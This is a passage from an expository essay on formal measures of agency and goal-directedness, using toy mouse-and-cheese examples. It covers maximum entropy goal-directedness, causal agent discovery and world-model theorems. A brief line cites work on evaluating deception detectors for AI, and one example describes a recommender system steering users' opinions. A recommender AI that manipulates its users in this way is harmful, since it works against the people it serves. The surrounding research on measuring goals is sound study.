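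The theory also implies that attributed beliefs can change differently from how they would under ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a mouse wants at least one bite of cheese and cannot tell whether its first bite was cheese. There is a 90 per cent chance that it was, in which case the next piece is on the left. Otherwise the next piece is on the right. The mouse should go right, because a second bite of cheese adds nothing. It therefore acts as if it were certain that its first bite was not cheese, whereas an ordinary Bayesian observer would be 90 per cent confident that the next piece is on the left. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

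*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes its result about deterministic policies as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cites *Agents and Devices* as an example of the kind of approach the result challenges. If every deterministic policy is optimal for some objective, optimal behaviour has no special feature to test for. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether observers can in principle tell agents from non-agents in this way.

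The theorem does not refute Orseau and colleagues' approach, which needs some goals to be less probable than others but does not need agents to be the only systems that fit a goal. The mouse that dreads one step to the right has a very contrived goal, which the prior can treat as improbable. But the theorem does mean that the prior alone must separate agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot rank the interpretations it permits, and that this leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others.

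*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows how permissive the consistency approach can be. A regulator keeps things within acceptable limits, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The paper proves that any system that succeeds at this can be interpreted as having beliefs about its surroundings, where a belief here is a set of possibilities without probabilities. This includes a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its single belief, roughly that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, never changes. Virgo and colleagues regard the doorstop's beliefs as trivial and those of a detective, which change with every clue, as genuine. They place many systems in between, but do not yet have a measure of the difference.

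*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often unsure of both an AI model's goals and its beliefs, so the same behaviour fits far too many combinations of the two.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

Orseau and colleagues' method requires a prior, and Virgo and colleagues' method requires someone to choose what counts as the system and what its goal is. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. These four choices make up a reference frame.

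An observer may draw the boundary of a person with a stick to include or exclude the stick. In a learning program, the boundary may enclose a whole neural network or only the last few layers. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables the observer puts in the model. The observer also needs a principle for setting aside meaningless goals, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of 20 °C.

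The fourth part is easiest to see with the mouse. The mouse adapts to the cheese in the sense that it goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when the cheese is on the right. By a stricter standard it doesn't adapt, because it follows the same rule in both cases.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and offer neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Their examples make a good case that one must choose a frame, but a weaker case that the choice is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and no such conversion exists yet for agency. Some frames may also be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, and by that standard we would have as little reason to attribute a goal to the broken thermostat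 as to Dennett's lectern.

Rajcic and Søgaard also conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. Further experiments could distinguish between some of these goals, but any goal they identified could be specified in still more detail.

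### A necessary condition inside the system

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, because the best poker player at the table may lose with bad cards, and two systems that behave alike may work differently inside. They propose looking at how a system transforms information, and distinguish three classes. Below, I denotes the input, R the response and ε random noise (not the error rate used earlier).

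Class I: R(t) = α(t)·I(t) + ε(t)

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t))

A Class I system only scales its input, by a factor α that does not depend on the input. A Class II system does more than scale its input and may have a memory, but its transformation T stays the same. In a Class III system, the system's own responses change T through the update rule G. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are.

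The simulations included one system of each class. The first was a simple switch, which responded to its input immediately and had no memory. The second was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past input. It responded with a constant lag and, once settled, traced the same voltage-current loop in every cycle. The third was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity. Its loop drifted and its lag grew. When the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, its response became stronger, while the ideal memristor's soon levelled off.

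This adds a test that needs no list of goals or prior over them and works on both electronics and living tissue. It also classifies some systems differently. A mouse with an inborn, unchanging reflex to turn towards cheese could never count as an agent, however reliably it got the cheese, but a mouse that changed how it searched might. AlphaGo's policy network would not count either when it plays with fixed weights and no memory, although Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites the intentional stance.

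The condition depends on the observer's choices more than Kagan and colleagues suggest. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes according to fixed equations, so if the sensitivity counts as part of its internal state, the whole device follows a single unchanging rule. Kagan and colleagues put the ideal memristor in Class II for that same reason. The observer chooses whether to describe a changing quantity as part of the state or part of the rule, a choice much like the one Abel and colleagues identify for adaptation. Kagan and colleagues' own examples show that the classes can be hard to tell apart, since they list classic on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in Class II.

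The three equations also do not refer to a goal. The adaptive memristor passes the test because past activity changes how it responds, and it would pass whether or not that change led to any outcome that could be called its goal.

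## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The result of Orseau and colleagues' method depends partly on which mechanical rules the observer lists. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues propose, compares the predictions that follow from a goal with a guess that gives every option the same probability, so it requires no such list. The more the predictions improve on the guess, the higher the score.

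### From a causal model to a score

The observer first draws a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model of the mouse has three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). The position affects the move because the mouse sees the cheese, and the position and move together determine whether the mouse gets it. The observer picks D as the candidate decision and supposes that the mouse maximises some utility function of T, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

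The observer next works out how a mouse with that goal would behave. A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as a skilful one, so MEG covers every level of competence. With these payoffs, a policy can have any expected utility from −1 to +1. For each level, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For example, a mouse has an expected utility of 0.6 if it always reaches the cheese when it is on the left and does so 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The most random policy with the same expected utility heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on.

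When there is only one decision, all these policies have the Boltzmann form that inverse reinforcement learning often assumes:

m(d | s) ∝ exp(β E[U | d, s])

Each level of expected utility has its own β. At β = 0 the model tosses a coin, at large positive values it nearly always goes to the cheese, and at large negative values it nearly always avoids it. The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

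Here m ranges over the most random policies, Pa_D is what the agent observes before decision D, and |D| is the number of options. E_π averages over what happens when the system follows its actual policy.

If a mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the model that best predicts its behaviour gives that choice a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69.

average log probability under the model: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

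log probability under a blind guess: log(1/2) = −0.69

score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model gives every move the mouse makes a probability of 1, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues give an expected utility of 0.8 for the model that best predicts a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. This looks like a slip, because with payoffs of +1 and −1 the expected utility is 0.6, which also fits their value of β. A model with an expected utility of 0.8 would go to the cheese 90 per cent of the time and would score 0.15 on this mouse. The published score of 0.19 is correct.

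We can read the score as evidence for the goal. Each move by the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of the goal over the blind guess, so the odds pass 100 to 1 after seven moves. With the 80 per cent mouse, this takes about 24 moves.

To find the best β, the observer compares the model's expected utility with the mouse's, raising β if the mouse does better and lowering it if the mouse does worse, until the two are equal. So, for a given utility function, policies with the same expected utility get the same score. For example, the mouse that always goes left when the cheese is on the left, but goes right only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right, also scores 0.19.

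| Mouse | Goes to the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 100% | +1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Usually towards it | 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually away from it | 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always away from it | 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but wanting cheese does nothing to predict it, so its score is 0.

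### Three propositions

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding any number to it, leaves the score unchanged. This would not hold if β were fixed. With β set to 1, the average log probability for the perfect mouse is −0.13 for payoffs of +1 and −1, but −0.018 for payoffs of +2 and −2, so doubling the payoffs would make the same mouse seem more goal-directed. MEG instead picks the best β for each utility function, so when the payoffs double, β halves and the score stays the same.

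The score is provably never negative and never exceeds the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. In a maze with ten two-way junctions, the maximum is 6.9, ten times that of the grid. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

The last proposition is that a system scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the outcome, every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that expected utility is the blind guess.

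The number that multiplies the utility function may be negative, which reverses the goal. A mouse that always avoids cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result because the score reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and missing the cheese every time by chance is as unlikely as finding it every time. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. A later measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), does use negative scores. It compares a system's performance with the best its own capabilities allow, so that 1 means full use of them, 0 means random performance and a negative score means worse than random.

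However, the minus sign brings back an assumption about the planner, because it suggests that a mouse that avoids cheese is averse to it. The mouse may instead want the cheese and be wrong about where it is. Behaviour alone cannot show which is true, as Levine points out in *Math for AI safety* (2026). The unsigned score leaves both possibilities open.

### When the goal is unknown

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The observer then chooses only the target variables, and the score is the highest that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the target is whether the mouse gets cheese, the observer has three cases to check: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or doesn't care.

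With many steps and many possible states, the observer needs a computer. For a single utility function, the program works backwards from the last step, as in backward induction, using

Q(d | s) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ_d′ exp(β Q(d′ | s′)) ]

where s′ is the next state and d′ is an option there. The logarithm is a smoothed maximum. When β is positive, a square from which several moves are good counts for more than a square with only one good move. If the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the program adjusts the network and β together to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the true score.

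The program needs to run other policies in the same environment, because a recording of the mouse doesn't show what the mouse would have obtained by behaving differently. The program does not need an explicit causal diagram.

Some objectives have no suitable utility function. Suppose a mouse wants only to be consistent, so that always going left and always going right are both acceptable and the other two deterministic policies are not. Whatever reward each move earns in each situation, the two consistent policies together earn exactly as much as the two inconsistent ones, so they cannot both earn more than both inconsistent ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites a similar general theorem that every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no reward based only on the current state can single out. If this mouse happened to always go left, it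 would score 0.69 for wanting to be on the left, even though that is not its goal.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

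In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took a random action with probability ε. In the other, it always followed the best policy, and the goal grew from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column. Each policy received one score for the environment's own reward and another for the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility function found |
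|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal length 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal length 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal length 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal length 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

More random policies generally got lower scores, as expected. But the score for the environment's reward fell surprisingly far, from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 when one action in ten was random. The cliff is a likely reason, because a random step near it can lose 10 points and the score depends only on the expected total.

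Making the goal larger generally lowered the score for the environment's reward, although the score rose slightly between lengths 3 and 4. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies earn a high reward, earning one is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The score for an unknown utility function stayed above 32 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those particular squares.

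The first row also shows that the search did not reach the best possible score. The environment's reward is itself a utility function over squares, so if the network can represent it, the best score should be at least 37.8, but the average over several runs was 34.3. The tests were also small and used policies of known quality, so they don't show how well the search would work on a large trained system.

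### Grids where the mouse makes no difference

Rajcic and Søgaard test the idea on cases where it might fail. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting cheese. They argue that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent would count as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

The proposition about causal influence implies that every policy in the empty grid scores 0 for cheese, whether the mouse searches every corner or sleeps, so nothing counts as goal-directed by default. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it does not prove that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean a lack of the goal.

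The score drops abruptly when the agent goes from having some influence over the outcome to having none. If a trapdoor takes the cheese away 99 times out of 100, whatever the mouse does, the mouse that always heads for the cheese still scores 0.69, because heading for it is still the only optimal policy. If the trapdoor works every time, the score is 0.

In another case a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whether it goes left or right. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the proposition applies depends on what it means to affect the utility. As MacDermott and colleagues state it, the proposition covers only models in which no arrows lead from the move to the utility, and one could draw such an arrow here. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. That is true of the black hole however one draws the diagram, so the score for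 ending up inside it is 0.

The objection still has some force when the goal is unknown. If the target variables include the direction from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from that side. None of the propositions determines whether that is a sensible target.

### How finely to describe a goal

None of the three propositions answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that one can always specify the mouse's goal in more detail.

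MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the mouse's moves affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. For example, if today's moves affect next week only through tomorrow's state, a mouse that is goal-directed about next week must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow. An observer can therefore look for signs of goal-directedness without waiting a week. But the observer cannot tell from the highest score whether the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake or for something the cheese leads to.

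By the same theorem, adding detail to the target never lowers the score. Suppose the mouse is in a maze with four arms, three of which contain cheese, and always takes the nearest piece. Its score for getting cheese is log(4/3), or 0.29. Its score for reaching that arm is log 4, or 1.39, although it may prefer that piece only because it is nearest. At the extreme, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues say that for this reason it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. They rely on the observer to leave actions out of the target, whereas Orseau and colleagues give less weight to goals that take longer to describe.

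Some of the ambiguity is only in how goals are worded. Abel and Ho treat a goal's written form as its syntax and its ranking of behaviours as its meaning. In a grid where cheese is the only food, "get the cheese" and "stop being hungry" can give the same ranking of all four policies. The two goals then have the same meaning in that grid, so a behavioural measure should give them the same score. Adding a nut to the grid could make their rankings differ.

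A goal may have no exact content beyond a certain level of detail. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer had no number in mind. Dennett argues that language often makes people state desires more exactly than they hold them. A mouse doesn't have to put its desires into words, and there may be no fact about whether it wants this piece of cheese or would be equally content with another. If so, it isn't a flaw in a measure that it doesn't distinguish between the two. But the observer still has to choose a level of detail before calculating anything, and the score will change with that choice.

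### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram contains a loop. MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops, and the three propositions also assume there are none. Researchers usually handle such cases by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model.

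An observer can score one mouse without solving the game by treating the other mouse as part of the surroundings, like the walls, provided the other mouse's way of responding stays the same. The loop also disappears if each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment earlier. The observer then only has to find out how much cheese the first mouse gets against this rival, and how much it would get with other policies.

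Suppose the rival reaches the cheese first half the time, whatever the first mouse does. A first mouse that always heads for the cheese still scores 0.69. Bluffing, by moving away to mislead its rival and then doubling back, need not lower its score, because the score covers the whole sequence of moves.

The objection does hold when the rival learns, because the score then describes the first mouse against an opponent whose behaviour will soon change. The score would then have to be recalculated.

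### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard use these cases to argue against objective measurement. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will of course find it.

MEG is a counterexample to that last remark. A mouse that decides by coin toss scores 0 for every goal, and a mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, whatever the observer hopes to find.

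The main claim is partly right. The observer chooses the target variables and the possible decisions, and Abel and colleagues count the principle of maximum entropy as one of the observer's commitments. The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

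Once two observers agree on all this, however, they will calculate the same number. Similarly, a chess rating means little outside its pool of players, but within that pool it is not a matter of opinion. Dennett held a similar view of beliefs and desires. Rajcic and Søgaard object that his account allows several equally good interpretations of one system and therefore gives up on objective measurement. Their conclusion follows only if objective measurement cannot involve any choice about what to measure.

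Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice in which neurons tracked progress through a task without having to represent the goal itself. They argue that if animals improve their behaviour one step at a time, the whole route need not be the best one. This is a problem for a measure that assumes optimal behaviour, but MEG allows for every level of competence.

Rajcic and Søgaard's alternative is to simulate many agents in realistic surroundings and watch for signs such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, but somebody would still have to decide what the agents were persisting at. They are open to using goal-directedness measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. That position is more defensible than the one in their title, and it is close to MacDermott and colleagues' own list of limitations.

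### What the score assumes about the menu

The propositions take the menu as given, and neither side gives this assumption much attention. The blind guess assigns equal probability to every option on the menu, so the score depends on which options the observer includes.

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone in place of the mouse. If the stone's only available action is "stay", there is nothing to predict, so the score is 0. But suppose the observer models the stone as able to go left, stay or go right, with cheese on one side. The stone never gets the cheese, and the most random policy that never gets it splits its moves equally between staying and going to the empty side. This policy gives "stay" a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a blind guess, so the stone scores log(3/2), or 0.41, for the goal of cheese. If the score were given a minus sign for doing worse than random, the stone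 would appear to avoid cheese, when in fact it cannot move.

An imaginary option can also make random behaviour look purposeful. Suppose the mouse tosses a coin to choose between left and right, but the observer wrongly believes it could also climb out of the grid and get no cheese. Choosing at random among three options would lead to the cheese a third of the time. The mouse finds it half the time, so its score rises from 0 to 0.06. The same mistake raises the score of a mouse that always goes to the cheese from 0.69 to 1.10, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

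Even when every listed option is real, the score depends on how the observer counts them. If the observer splits "right" into three slightly different paths, the perfect mouse's score rises from 0.69 to 0.84. *LESS is More* (2020) tested a similar effect on people's choices. Participants chose between a route on the left and one on the right, and then some saw two more routes that resembled the right-hand one. The Boltzmann model predicts that the extra routes will draw people away from the left, but people's choices were closer to the predictions of a model that accounts for similarity between options.

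Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated a robot that infers a person's reward function from their choices but is wrong about which options they had. When the options were randomly generated, the median loss from this mistake was zero, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good policy. But in the worst cases, its estimate moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

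Their example is a shopper who wants peanuts and notices only an expensive pack in flashy wrapping, though a cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. The robot assumes that the shopper saw both, and concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. MEG has the same weakness. If both packs are counted as options, a shopper who buys the flashy one every time scores 0.69 for the number of peanuts, the same as someone trying to get as few peanuts as possible. If only the pack they noticed is counted, the score is 0.

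## Changing goals and consequences to see whether behaviour adapts

MEG scores a policy in the environment where the observer finds it. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese and goes to it. Moving the cheese to the right would distinguish the two mice.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also, in a sense, optimal for stopping the water, but it is not an agent because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Garrabrant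 made the same point with the stone that crushes a flower.

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent. They also say that when a system has just two possible moves, every policy has such a short description that describing it by a goal is no shorter. In the two-move grid, the invented priors kept the probability that the perfect mouse was an agent at two-thirds, however long anyone watched it, whereas an experimenter who changes the grid doesn't need such priors.

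### A mouse on ice

Their main example is also a mouse, but this one has to move before it knows where the cheese is. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

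| p (goes where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The causal model has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the square, q for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. Changing an ordinary variable, for example by picking the mouse up and putting it on the left, affects one trial. Changing a mechanism, for example by scattering grit on the ice, affects every trial from then on, so the mouse has time to learn about the change.

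To find out which mechanisms affect which, the experimenter changes one and checks whether a second changes, while holding the others fixed. When p or q falls below one half, the mouse's decision rule switches from right to left. Changing the mouse's rule has no effect on the ice. So the experimenter draws arrows from the ice and the cheese to the decision rule. These arrows run against the order of events in a trial, because the mouse chooses before it slips or eats.

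Two further checks distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. First, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by dropping cheese into the mouse's square on a fixed share of trials, wherever the mouse is. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Second, the experimenter puts the mouse on a conveyor belt, so its choice no longer affects where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the cheese as well, its earlier responses depended on the consequences of its choice. The experimenter labels the choice a decision and the cheese its utility.

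Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Another is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from other agents'. If a human and a robot assistant share one utility, they violate this assumption, and the procedure wrongly merges them into a single agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter records. If nobody recorded the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its goal.

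The procedure does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their cheese-hating minimiser would respond to every change just as the maximiser does.

Kenton and colleagues' test can, however, reveal influence that an ordinary causal diagram does not show. One proposal for stopping recommendation systems from nudging users towards extreme views was to reward the systems for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks. On an ordinary causal diagram, such a system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers often build the user model from past clicks. If the way recommendations affect people's opinions changed, the model would change too, and the system would learn to recommend different things. By the test, the system is therefore influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

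### Reversed controls, with and without retraining

Suppose the mouse is a neural network that learned by trial and error to reach cheese it can see in a simulated grid without ice, and that its weights no longer change. The experimenter now swaps the controls, so that "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. With the cheese on the left, the network still outputs "left", moves right and misses, however long the experiment runs. If the experimenter trains it again with the swapped controls, it learns to output "right" and reaches the cheese.

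The training process adapted to the change, but the trained policy did not. Kenton and colleagues accept that, under their definition, the training process is an agent and the policy it produces generally is not. They treat a thermostat similarly. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

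Whether behaviour adapts can depend on how long the experimenter waits. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who reaches for a coat in cold weather with a species that evolves thicker fur. Both adapt, but the person does so much faster. They add that language models can learn some things from a prompt, without any change to their weights.

A network with a memory could do the same in the grid. If its training had included both normal and swapped controls, it might try a move, see where it ended up and adjust. Its behaviour would adapt within a few steps without any change to its weights. Arguably, it would still be following a single fixed rule, "test the controls, then head for the cheese". Abel and colleagues raised this difficulty about the mouse that follows the cheese from side to side, and changing the controls doesn't remove it. For practical purposes, it is enough to say which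 change the system adapts to and how fast. Slow adaptation matters to a developer choosing a training environment, while people who have to live with the finished system need to know about fast adaptation.

### An agent that takes its goal as input

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. Their agent is literally a function from goals to behaviour:

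π: (history, goal) → action

Given a goal, π returns an ordinary policy, so π is a kind of planner that takes a stated goal instead of a reward function. The experimenter can give π different goals in turn and compare the results, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only the policy a planner produces.

The simplest goals require the agent to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence is several of these goals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of goals it contains. An either-or goal lists several sequences, and the agent meets it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

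The agent must also be competent. For every goal of depth n or less, it has to satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success))

where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. This condition concerns only results, and Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent reasons. They do assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the agent sees the current state, and that the effects of actions don't change over time.

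Write P for the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P = 0.75, as in the ice example. With a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the truth for goals of depth 101, and within about 0.02 at depth 1,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate also gives an estimate within about 0.065 if it maintains that rate at depth 901. An agent that can pursue long enough sequences, however badly, must therefore have learned accurate information about what its actions do.

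Rare events are an exception. Suppose a trapdoor opens once in a thousand moves. An agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by nearly 0.005 (almost five times its true value), so it may not need to know that the trapdoor exists.

### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

To estimate p for the icy grid, the experimenter offers the mouse a choice between two bets as a single either-or goal. In both, the mouse must try to go right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. It achieves the goal if its opening move is left and at most k of the ten attempts take it right, or if its opening move is right and more than k do. The mouse can't control how often it slips, so the best it can do is bet on the more likely result.

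| k | Chance that at most k attempts work | Chance that more than k work | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | right |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | right |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | left |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.06 | left |

As k rises, the mouse switches from one bet to the other at k = 8, so the estimate is (k − ½)/10 = 0.75. This is exactly right partly by luck, since any p between about 0.74 and 0.84 would produce the same switch. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to between about 0.744 and 0.754. The experimenter doesn't have to wait for the attempts, because the mouse's first move shows which bet it prefers.

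A less reliable mouse makes the result less precise. With a failure rate of 0.1, it may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least 90% of the better one's. At k = 7 the chances are 0.474 and 0.526, a ratio of just over 0.9, so the mouse might switch at 7 and the estimate would be 0.65.

The bets measure a probability much as Amin and Singh's gambles measure how much a mouse wants a crumb. They also separate what a mouse wants from what it expects its moves to lead to, which the composite task v∘f combines. Suppose two mice go left, one because it likes cheese and expects to find it there, the other because it dislikes cheese and expects to find it on the right. If both will pursue whatever goal the experimenter gives them, the experimenter can ask both for cheese, and the first will go left and the second right. Since both now have the same goal, any remaining difference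 in behaviour must come from their expectations.

Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing counterpart to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and an environment. Their method derives the environment from a policy and its goals.

Strictly, the method recovers the true environment, because the competence condition requires the agent to succeed nearly as often as possible in reality. Richens and colleagues note that a small change to the condition makes the same bets reveal the agent's beliefs. The agent must then choose policies that would succeed nearly as often as possible if its own world model were correct. A mouse that wrongly believed it never slipped would bet on more than k successes until k reached 10, and the estimate would be 0.95.

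Under either condition, the agent must pursue the goals it receives. A mouse that always moved left first, whatever goal it was given, would seem to believe that its attempts almost never work. The theorem doesn't cover this mouse, because it would fail to achieve most of the goals. The method reveals what a system knows by assuming that it pursues goals, so it can't show whether the system is goal-directed.

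### Why one-step goals are not enough

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need to know exactly how likely each move is to succeed. If the experimenter asks the mouse to be on the right after one move, the mouse needs to know only which move makes that more likely. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 99 and 1 per cent or 3 and 2 per cent.

Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every one-step goal, its policy may give no information about any transition probability. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so the agent's policy is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. Taking the argmax loses information here too. Longer goals avoid this problem by letting the experimenter compare one uncertain event with many combinations of repeated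 attempts.

### Recovering a model from simulated agents

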